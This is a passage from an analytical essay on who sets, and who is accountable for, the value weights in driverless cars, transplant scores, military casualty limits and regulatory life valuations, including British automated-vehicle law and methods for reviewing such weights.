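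The party with the authority to set a weight is often not the one liable for its effects, meaning the one legally required to pay compensation or accept punishment when someone gets hurt. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that under a British law of 2018, the insurer must compensate the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer pays although it chose none of the car's weights. This helps the victim, but they can be paid without learning why the car steered towards them.

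### The manufacturer's engineers

Engineers know what a car's sensors can detect and how its software behaves, and they can correct a bad weight across a whole fleet with one update.

However, their employer sells cars to their passengers, not to pedestrians. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) expect market pressure to push manufacturers towards cars that put their passengers first, as the Mercedes representative said his company's would. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) objects to private moral coding more generally. It argues that road users need to know the principles a car follows and be able to agree to them, and that this requires a public framework.

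Engineers also have a weaker legal excuse than drivers. Many legal systems have a defence called necessity, which excuses someone who causes harm to escape a serious danger, but a programmer who chooses in advance is not in danger. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would let a programmer choose to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

### The owner's ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues propose letting the passenger choose, using a control they call the ethical knob. It has three settings:

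- **altruistic:** the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people
- **impartial:** everyone counts equally, so the car minimises deaths
- **egoistic:** the car saves its passengers at other people's expense

The knob lets people act on their differing moral views, and neither a company nor the state requires anyone to die for a stranger. A parent could change the setting when a child is on board. Because the person choosing is also the person in danger, the necessity defence might apply again, although the passenger could still have to pay compensation.

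Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. If the passenger's life has a weight of x, another person's has a weight of 1 − x. The car compares:

- swerving: x × the chance that the passenger dies
- going straight: (1 − x) × the chance that the other person dies

Suppose x is 0.6, so the passenger has a weight of 0.6 and the other person has a weight of 0.4, which makes the passenger count 1.5 times as much. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the other person, the weighted risks are 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the chance of killing the other person is 70% instead, the weighted risk of going straight is 0.28, so the car goes straight and hits them. A car that weighted both people equally would have swerved.

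With the knob set to 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and they want regulators or courts to limit how far a setting can favor the passenger. If the knob allowed an illegal setting, the manufacturer would be liable as well as the passenger. In Germany, the rule against ranking people outside the car below its occupants would presumably cap the setting at 0.5.

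The knob therefore doesn't remove the need for a public decision. It also has no effect when the passenger is safe and the car must hit either one passer-by or several pedestrians. Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths in that case. They expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, which would discourage passengers from choosing them but let richer passengers buy priority over other people.

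### The prisoner's dilemma

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued that personal settings would make everyone less safe. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people in two cars. One car carries two people and the other carries one, and each person is equally likely to be the one alone. Everyone in one of the cars must die.

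If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, and each is equally likely to determine the outcome, the expected number of deaths is 1.5.

Call one of the three people Johanna. Her chance of dying depends on her own setting and everyone else's:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
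| Johanna protects herself | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

Johanna's setting matters only when she is alone and her car determines the outcome, which has a 1 in 6 chance of happening. In that case a selfish setting saves her, so it lowers her risk of dying by 1 in 6 whatever the others choose. The others have the same incentive, but if all three choose the selfish setting, each has a 1 in 2 chance of dying, compared with 1 in 3 if they all choose to minimise deaths. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because the choice that is best for each person leaves all three worse off when everyone makes it.

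Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on every car. Bracanović quotes the setting's rule in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The argument works if people are equally likely to be in either position. Someone who always drives alone would die in every crash of this kind under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if everyone were selfish, so that person has no selfish reason to accept the rule. Pedestrians have a stronger case for it, because they have no setting to choose and bear much of the danger from other people's selfish settings.

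Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish passenger uses bystanders merely as a means of survival, and that the state does the same when it sacrifices a few people to save more. He wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another. Nobody would then decide in advance whom to sacrifice, but the car's choices would still imply weights.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

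Surveys suggest that many owners would choose the selfish setting. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

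Participants were less keen to ride in such a car themselves. When they imagined travelling with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

Respondents didn't want the government to decide either. Even when a car's sacrifice would save ten people, average support for requiring it by law was between 33 and 46 out of 100. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

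Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on a region's roads. If driverless cars that protect their passengers took over half the traffic and prevented 80% of the deaths in that half, they would save 400 people a year. If the requirement raised that 80% to 82% but cut the cars' share of traffic to a fifth, they would save 164.

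This is a serious argument against strict early regulation, because such dilemmas are rare, while the other safety benefits apply on every trip. But the argument depends on how buyers would actually behave. The participants were judging imaginary cars just after reading scenarios in which they themselves died, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes may change. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys.

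### The public

A survey or a citizens' assembly can include pedestrians and cyclists, whom neither the manufacturer nor the owner represents. An assembly can also hear evidence and debate it before deciding.

Bracanović objects that a majority can be wrong, and that a vote wouldn't settle whether a rule is right, just as it doesn't settle whether capital punishment is right. A majority could also favour itself. If most voters travel by car, they could choose weights that put more risk on cyclists. If the weights turn out badly, nobody can hold the respondents accountable.

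Officials can avoid some of these problems by treating the public's answers as advice. The committee that designed the US lung score did this with its 196 participants. The British government did something similar when it held six workshops on how safe driverless cars should be. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation paper, participants gave moderate support to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, but often found the phrase ambiguous. This approach keeps officials responsible for the decision, but it also lets them ignore advice they don't like. One participant suggested a numerical safety standard, which the government decided against.

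### The legislature

An elected parliament can bind every manufacturer at once, and voters can remove its members. Kirchmair thinks only lawmakers have the standing to decide in advance who will die. Bracanović, like the German Ethics Commission, worries about the state prescribing the right choice. This objection has some force against a rule that orders people to sacrifice themselves, but less against one that stops them from sacrificing others.

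Many weights are also too technical for a statute. Parliament could hardly debate the exponent on the worst harm in Geisslinger's planner each time the software changed, but it could decide whether passengers and pedestrians count equally and leave the details to a regulator.

### Delegated power in Britain

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise driverless cars in Great Britain. The secretary must first decide that a car can drive itself safely and legally. In judging safety, the secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles.

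The secretary writes this statement, within limits set by Parliament. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. The secretary must consult representatives of industry, road users and road safety groups. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The secretary can't authorise any car until a statement is in force.

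The UK has no statement of safety principles for automated vehicles in force yet. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the government published a draft in June 2026 and that the consultation closed on 9 September. In October the department still had to analyse the responses, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026). Lightwood, a minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final version should come before it in 2027.

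The draft has ten principles, most of which describe good driving, such as behaving predictably and adapting to the weather. Principle 6 comes closest to setting a weight. It says cars should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

The draft doesn't define "disproportionate". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote a case from Goodall in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thinks this may not be acceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. Under Principle 6, the secretary could argue for either answer. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, write that their law firm finds some of the wording too weak and wants cars to take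 active steps to minimise risk instead of just seeking to.

The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, mainly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. That reasoning is clearly right for deaths. Koopman and Widen put Britain's rate at about one death per 192 million miles. A fleet that killed nobody would still have to drive about 576 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower.

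But this reasoning applies to targets for how often cars crash, not to weights in their software. Regulators can write a rule that an occupant counts no more than a pedestrian without crash data, and Germany already has one. The choice of behaviours over numerical targets, which the trade association techUK welcomed, also leaves manufacturers to set the weights.

Delegation lets a regulator draw on expertise and revise its rules faster than Parliament could. It can also weaken public control, as when the board that runs the US lung score changed the weights under an emergency procedure before asking for public comment. Britain's Act sets stricter rules for the first statement than for revisions, which can take effect without a vote.

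### Who would answer for a British crash

Suppose the scheme is running, and an authorised car swerves into a cyclist to avoid a van. Several parties would have some responsibility:

- The transport secretary, who wrote the principles and authorised the car, answers to Parliament and must publish a yearly report on how automated vehicles perform.
- A company called the authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. The secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car breaks a traffic law or no longer meets the standard.
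- The insurer compensates the cyclist.
- The person in the driving seat, whom the law calls the user-in-charge, generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

None of these parties has to be the engineer who set the weight for a cyclist, but the secretary could probably find out who did. The Act lets the secretary demand information from the company and require it to produce employees for questioning, and a company that withholds the information commits an offence. These powers help only if somebody at the company can explain the car's choice. The draft principles leave out explainability, which the government says belongs elsewhere in the rules.

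Liability is less clear for the robotaxis that Uber and the software company Wayve began running in London in September 2026. Each has a safety driver who must watch the road. Anthony Gold doubts that the 2018 law on insurers covers cars that a person has to monitor, so an injured cyclist might have to prove that someone was at fault.

### Courts after the event

A court hears a case after the crash has happened, so it doesn't have to foresee every crash. It can also make the people who designed the car explain themselves under oath. For a bereaved family, court may be the only place where anyone has to answer for the death.

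Courts are much worse at setting weights for a fleet. In the earlier braking case, if the car brakes and the pedestrian dies, the pedestrian's family will argue that it should have swerved. If it swerves and the occupant dies, the occupant's family will argue that it should have braked. A manufacturer could lose both lawsuits and still not know which choice to program.

Koopman and Widen want driverless cars to avoid negligent driving as well as reduce total harm. They define negligence as failing to take the care an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. In one of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but the remaining deaths all happen because cars roll through stop signs. A court could find that driving negligent without assigning a weight to anyone. The test helps much less when a car must hit one of two people, because there may be no agreed way for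 a careful driver to choose.

### Gaps in accountability

The next table compares who has authority and who is answerable in seven cases. Being answerable includes having to explain a decision to a superior or a regulator, even where nobody can sue.

| Case | Who set the value | Who can change it | Who is answerable | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US value of a statistical life | Transport officials, using nine wage studies | The department | The agency that uses it in a rule | The White House, Congress and the courts |
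| German crash rules | Parliament and the transport ministry, with manufacturers filling the gaps | The same bodies | The manufacturer | The Federal Motor Transport Authority and the courts |
| Munich driving algorithm | Researchers, using 247 people's answers | Anyone who runs the code | Nobody, until someone puts it in a car | – |
| Public surveys | Respondents, and the researchers who chose the questions | The researchers | Nobody, until someone adopts the results | – |
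| US donor lungs | OPTN's board, advised by its committee | The board | The board | The federal agency HRSA |
| Military casualty limits | Senior commanders | Senior commanders | Mainly the officer who approves the strike | Superiors, investigators and courts |
| Language models | Nobody on purpose | The developer, by retraining | The developer, in principle | Unclear |

Responsibility is clearest for the donor lung score, because one board sets the weights, can change them and has to defend them. This doesn't guarantee good weights, and critics strongly oppose the latest ones, but they know whom to complain to and which numbers they want changed.

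Responsibility for a military casualty limit is easier to avoid. Suppose the limit is 20 civilian deaths, and an officer approves a strike on one junior fighter that kills 15 civilians. The officer can say that the strike was within the limit. The commander who set the limit can reply that the officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. Both are partly right, and there may be nobody who defends the choice of 20.

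German law leaves the manufacturer to decide whether its car counts the people at risk, and Britain's draft principles would create a similar gap. The manufacturer then has authority that no parliament deliberately gave it, and can use it without breaking any rule.

Weights from surveys and research code have authors, but no one has a duty to defend them in use. If a carmaker adopted Geisslinger's weights, it would make more sense to treat the carmaker as their author from that day, since it could have refused them. The carmaker might say that the public had chosen the weights, but the 247 respondents never agreed to set them for cars on sale, and Geisslinger never sold a car.

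A language model's developer could not use the same excuse, because it has no outside author to blame. It might instead say that nobody intended the exchange rates. That defence is reasonable if the developer didn't know about them, but weaker after researchers have published them.

People at risk from a decision often have little say in it. Civilians in Gaza and Afghanistan had no vote in the countries whose commanders set the casualty limits. Some people have more say. Patients could comment on the lung score, and pedestrians in Germany can vote for the parliament that writes the traffic law.

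## How weights can be justified and reviewed

People who can't agree on a weight may still agree on a fair way to choose it. The philosopher Norman Daniels makes this argument about health care in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000). Some countries asked national commissions to write principles for rationing treatment, but the principles proved too general to settle real cases. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how much priority to give the worst-off.

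Daniels developed a fair process with the psychiatrist James Sabin. It has four conditions, which Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, summarise:

- **publicity:** anyone can find out what the decision makers decided and why
- **relevance:** they rely on reasons that the people affected can accept as relevant
- **revision and appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it
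- **enforcement:** someone makes sure that the decision makers meet the other three conditions

A regulator of driverless cars might publish how much weight a cyclist's risk gets relative to an occupant's, and explain why. It couldn't justify the weight by saying that occupants are the paying customers, since cyclists have no reason to accept that. A cycling group could challenge the weight, and the regulator could ban cars that didn't use it.

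### A fair process can produce a wrong number

*From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares such decisions to criminal trials. People can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate because the trial was fair, even if they think the verdict was wrong. Similarly, a committee could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still give distance too much weight in a transplant score.

Consulting the public doesn't remove this risk. In the late 1980s, Oregon held a consultation on what its public insurance for poor people should cover, and participants ranked vasectomies above hip replacements. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) cite this as a case of lay people deciding badly in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*

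The four conditions also don't guarantee consistency. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid imagines an expensive chemotherapy that extends life by two months for about 60% of patients who have no other options. An insurer could cover it in the first half of the year, to give desperate patients a last chance, and refuse it in the second half, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Both reasons are relevant, even though the decisions conflict. Rid would add conditions requiring consistency, impartiality and public involvement. In *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) raises the related worry that custom and vested interests can steer a committee that settles conflicts by intuition. Explicit weights would help because the insurer would have to change a number to reverse its decision, and somebody might notice the change.

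Public trust is weak evidence that a process meets the conditions. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* found stable support for an Israeli committee, although in 2019 no statute required the committee to publish its decisions or reasons.

### Trade-offs that a lay reader can judge

Few people can say whether $14.2 million is the right value for a statistical life, but they can ask themselves whether they would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death.

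Reviewers can restate a car's weights too. At $14.2 million a life, a car would accept up to a 1-in-355 chance of killing a pedestrian to avoid $40,000 of damage, if nobody else was at risk. Restating weights can expose mistakes, such as the 2,000 disrupted right turns that equalled one pedestrian in Google's table. But wording affects people's judgements, as it affected GPT-4o's, so a reviewer should restate each trade-off in more than one way.

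### Sensitivity analysis of the braking case

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to a calculation to see whether the decision changes. In the braking case, swerving costs $54,200 at $14.2 million a life. If p is the pedestrian's chance of death when the car brakes, the two actions cost the same when:

p × $14.2 million = $54,200

This gives a p of about 0.38%, so swerving is better until the pedestrian's risk falls below that. The same method gives a break-even point for every input, with the others held fixed:

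| Input | Estimate | The car should brake if the true figure is | Size of error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk if the car brakes | 2% | below 0.38% | 5.2 times too high |
| Occupant's risk if the car swerves | 0.1% | above 1.7% | 17 times too low |
| Damage to parked cars | $40,000 | above $270,000 | 6.7 times too low |
| Value of a life | $14.2 million | below $2.1 million | 6.7 times too high |

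The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) set the low and high values for sensitivity tests at about 56% and 140% of its main figure. Applying those percentages to $14.2 million gives a range of about $8.0 million to $19.8 million, and the car should swerve at every value in that range.

However, the estimate of the pedestrian's risk could easily be wrong by a factor of five. The 2% figure applies only if the shape in the road is a person. If there is only a 15% chance that it is a person rather than a plastic bag, the risk of killing someone falls to 0.3% and the car should brake. An error in the estimated probability can therefore matter more than a moderate change in the value of a life. The department's range for that value affects the choice only when the pedestrian's risk is between about 0.30% and 0.60%.

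Testing one input at a time can miss errors that combine. Suppose the pedestrian's risk is really 1%, the occupant's is 0.4%, the damage is $60,000 and a life counts as $8.0 million. No single change would reverse the decision, but together they make braking cheaper, at $80,000 against $92,000. The department has encouraged analysts to use Monte Carlo methods, which repeatedly vary all the inputs at random. It also warns them not to imply that they know how likely each VSL is to be right.

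Sensitivity analysis is also an alternative to withholding a number. When the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on cleaner air, one of its complaints was that earlier estimates lacked ranges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). Under Biden, the agency had estimated that each dollar spent on reducing fine particles could bring as much as $77 in health benefits. At that upper estimate, the benefits would exceed the costs unless the agency had overstated them at least 77-fold. A range would show whether the benefits also exceeded the costs at the lower estimates.

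### Scoring policies on many criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis splits a complicated choice into separate criteria. People score each option on each criterion, and an analyst combines the scores using weights. Dubljevic, List and colleagues used it in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* to compare policies for introducing driverless cars, not choices in a crash.

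Nineteen experts considered 13 harms, from deaths to lost driving jobs, and eight benefits. They compared having no driverless cars, unregulated ones, regulated ones owned privately, and regulated ones owned only by commercial fleets. Regulated fleets scored best on both harms and benefits. In a simple sensitivity test, the policies ranked in much the same order on a 4-point scale as on a 10-point scale.

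The list of criteria in the study by Dubljevic and colleagues may count some things twice, since it includes injuries to others as a harm and a decrease in pedestrian injuries and deaths as a benefit. Most of the experts were also co-authors of the study. But the researchers published their data and software, so a critic can remove a criterion and recalculate the result.

### Predicted and actual harm

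Reviewers can check some inputs against what happens. If a model predicts 10 deaths and 20 people die, the model needs correcting. The American military, however, rarely made this comparison for its airstrikes.

Engineers can check predictions about common events, such as how fast a car is moving when it hits something or how closely it passes a cyclist, much more easily than predictions about rare ones. To show with 95% confidence that the pedestrian's risk was below 0.38%, a company would need about 780 similar incidents in which the car braked and nobody died, and it could not collect these from cars that always swerve.

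A model may also leave out a harm. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) gives the example of a car that obeys the law but makes cyclists uncomfortable. The paper proposes comparing operating data with feedback from the people affected to find conflicts the designers missed.

These checks can correct probabilities and estimates of severity, but no count of deaths can show how many dollars a death should be worth.

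### Similar decisions

A reviewer can also compare the weights used in similar decisions. The U.S. Department of Transportation gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $13.7 million for 2024. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley, 2025) gives the health department's figure as $13.6 million in 2024 dollars. The two figures are consistent, but both could be wrong in the same way, especially if the departments rely on similar research.

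The same test applies to different decisions by one machine. Suppose a car brakes in the original case but swerves when swerving would do $200,000 of damage to the parked cars, and the risks to people are the same. The first choice implies that a life is worth less than $2.1 million, and the second that it is worth more than $10.5 million. These values conflict, so an engineer should look for a bug or for a consideration that the comparison left out.

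### Recovering weights from an opaque system

Earlier researchers recovered implied weights from reward formulas, transplant rankings and language models' answers. In *Ethics2vec*, Gianluca Bontempi (2025) proposes a way to recover them from a machine whose cost function is hidden. He assumes that the machine's behaviour is optimal for some set of weights, then infers those weights from the behaviour.

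His simplest case is a car that brakes when its sensors give a high enough score to the possibility that an object is a person. A lower threshold makes the car miss fewer people but brake for more plastic bags. At the best threshold, the gain from lowering it slightly exactly equals the cost:

loss from a needless stop / loss from missing a person = slope × (share of objects that are people / share that are not)

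The slope is the increase in the share of people detected divided by the increase in the share of bags that make the car brake. Suppose a car meets 100 people and 9,900 bags. A slightly lower threshold would make it brake for an additional 1% of the bags, which is 99 needless stops, and detect an additional 0.1% of the people, which is 0.1 of a person on average. If the existing threshold is optimal, missing one person counts as much as 990 needless stops.

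Bontempi tested this on 20 simulated agents with different weights and recovered the ratios between the weights from the agents' behaviour. He then extended the method to a car's speed. If driving 1 km/h faster raises the chance of an accident by 0.01 percentage points and lowers the chance of being late by 1 percentage point, keeping the same speed implies that an accident is 100 times as bad as being late.

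Bontempi's final formula for speed seems to contain a mistake. Suppose that at a second moment, the extra 1 km/h adds 0.04 points to the accident risk and again takes 1 point off the risk of lateness. His condition for the whole trip uses the ratio of the totals, 2 to 0.05, which is 40. His printed formula adds the ratios from each moment, 100 and 25, which gives 125.

The method also needs a lot of information about a supposedly opaque machine. To estimate the slope, a tester needs the car's internal scores or a way to vary its threshold, because its decisions at one threshold give only one point on the curve. For choices about speed, the tester needs to know how the risks change with speed, which Bontempi assumed was known in the simulations. If the car isn't optimal, the recovered weights may reflect an engineering error instead of a value judgement.

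Bontempi gives the example of a car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert and is then used in crowded Naples. He says an Italian who accepts its driving style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than its designers intended. The car's behaviour does imply that lower weight, but the owner may not know the risks.

Methods for reviewing a car's trade-offs will matter more if companies train cars on human judgements. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes using human feedback to train the part of a car that makes ethical decisions. One version aims to minimise casualties, and another follows Kant's ban on using people merely as means. Reviewers would still have to find out what trade-offs the trained system makes.

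### Expiry dates

A weight can stay in use because nobody has to justify it again. NICE had not formally raised its cost-effectiveness thresholds since its creation in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. Its quality-of-life ratings also relied on data from the early 1990s until 2026, as NICE (2026) acknowledged when it consulted on replacing them. NICE has since adopted new ratings, according to Lamb (2026) in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. Lamb writes for the drug industry's trade association, which warns that the new ratings could restrict access to some medicines that improve life without extending it.

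An expiry date forces someone to decide on a weight again, as the one-year limit on the 2026 lung score should. An automatic update, like the yearly adjustment of the VSL, changes the number without requiring a new decision. Planned updates can also lapse. In 2013, the US Department of Transportation promised to update the VSL yearly, but the Institute for Safer Trucking's *IST Statement on DOT Increase of Value of Statistical Life* says the department had not raised the figure for several years before the increase to $11.6 million.

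Frequent decisions about a number give lobbyists more chances to influence it. But a rule without an expiry date can also be unstable. The White House budget office replaced its 2003 guide to cost-benefit analysis in 2023, then restored the old version in February 2025, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records.

Policy makers must also decide what happens if nobody reviews the weights in time. If the old weights stay in force, people who like them have a reason to delay, whereas a manufacturer whose car would lose its authorisation has a strong reason to take part in the review. The period between reviews also has to be long enough to produce evidence, which could take years for a small fleet.

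### How the seven cases did

The next table gives the clearest results for each case. "Never faced" means that nobody appears to have published such a test.

| Case | Passed | Failed | Never faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US value of a statistical life | Plain trade-offs; sensitivity analysis | Consistency: costs per year of life saved varied enormously between rules | An expiry date |
| German crash rules | Equal rank for occupants and outsiders is easy to understand | Plain trade-offs: the law gives no exchange rate between small risks and property | Recovery of the weights in manufacturers' software |
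| Munich driving algorithm | Sensitivity analysis with several sets of weights | First check of estimated risk against simulated harm | A check against harm on real roads |
| Public surveys | Sensitivity analysis of the kidney scores | Plain trade-offs: one model preferred a legal killing to an illegal injury | A check against harm in use |
| US donor lungs | Plain trade-offs; simulations with different weights; an expiry date for the 2026 revision | Prediction for blood type O, which OPTN then corrected | A full year's results under the 2026 weights |
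| Military casualty limits | Plain trade-offs, such as 20 civilians for one junior fighter | Routine checks of predicted deaths | Recovery of implied weights from approval records |
| Language models | Plain trade-offs between lives | Sensitivity to wording | A direct test of how agents divide help between nationalities |

Passing a test doesn't make a weight acceptable. The military limit is very easy to understand, which is partly why it shocks people.

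The lung score comes closest to meeting Daniels and Sabin's conditions. OPTN publishes its weights and reasons, patients' doctors can appeal to a review board, and a federal agency oversees the network. The emergency revision, which came before any public comment, met the conditions less well. In Germany, the authorities can inspect a car's software, but a cyclist has no similar right. Military limits usually stay secret while commanders use them, so civilians can't challenge them.

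### What publication could cost

Publishing a weight can help people exploit it. If an enemy knows that a strike is allowed to put at most 20 civilians at risk, it can keep 21 near a commander. A drug company that knows the NHS's upper threshold can set its price to match. If that threshold rises from £30,000 to £35,000 per QALY, the company can charge up to £49,000 more than the existing treatment for a medicine that adds 1.4 QALYs, instead of £42,000, with no extra benefit to patients.

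Publishing a weight also makes it easier for outsiders to put political pressure on the people who set it. In *Medical Treatments*, the minister Zubir Ahmed (2026) told a member of parliament that Britain's threshold rose in line with a trade deal. The health economist Rhiannon Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, fears that drug companies will press for further rises to match inflation. But the British and American governments could have negotiated over drug spending even if the threshold had been secret.

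Viscusi's experiment with potential jurors suggests that punitive damages may be a carmaker's greatest cost. If a company keeps its weights secret, a court might order it to disclose them after a death, when they would look worse.

Partial disclosure can reduce these drawbacks. An army could publish its limits and compare predicted with actual deaths after a war. A carmaker could show its weights to a regulator in confidence and publish only the main trade-offs. The regulator could then enforce the rules, but Daniels would still object if the reasons were secret, because people shouldn't have to accept decisions about their wellbeing without knowing the reasons for them. A cyclist would need to know whether a cyclist's life is given the same weight as a passenger's, and why, but may not need to see the source code.
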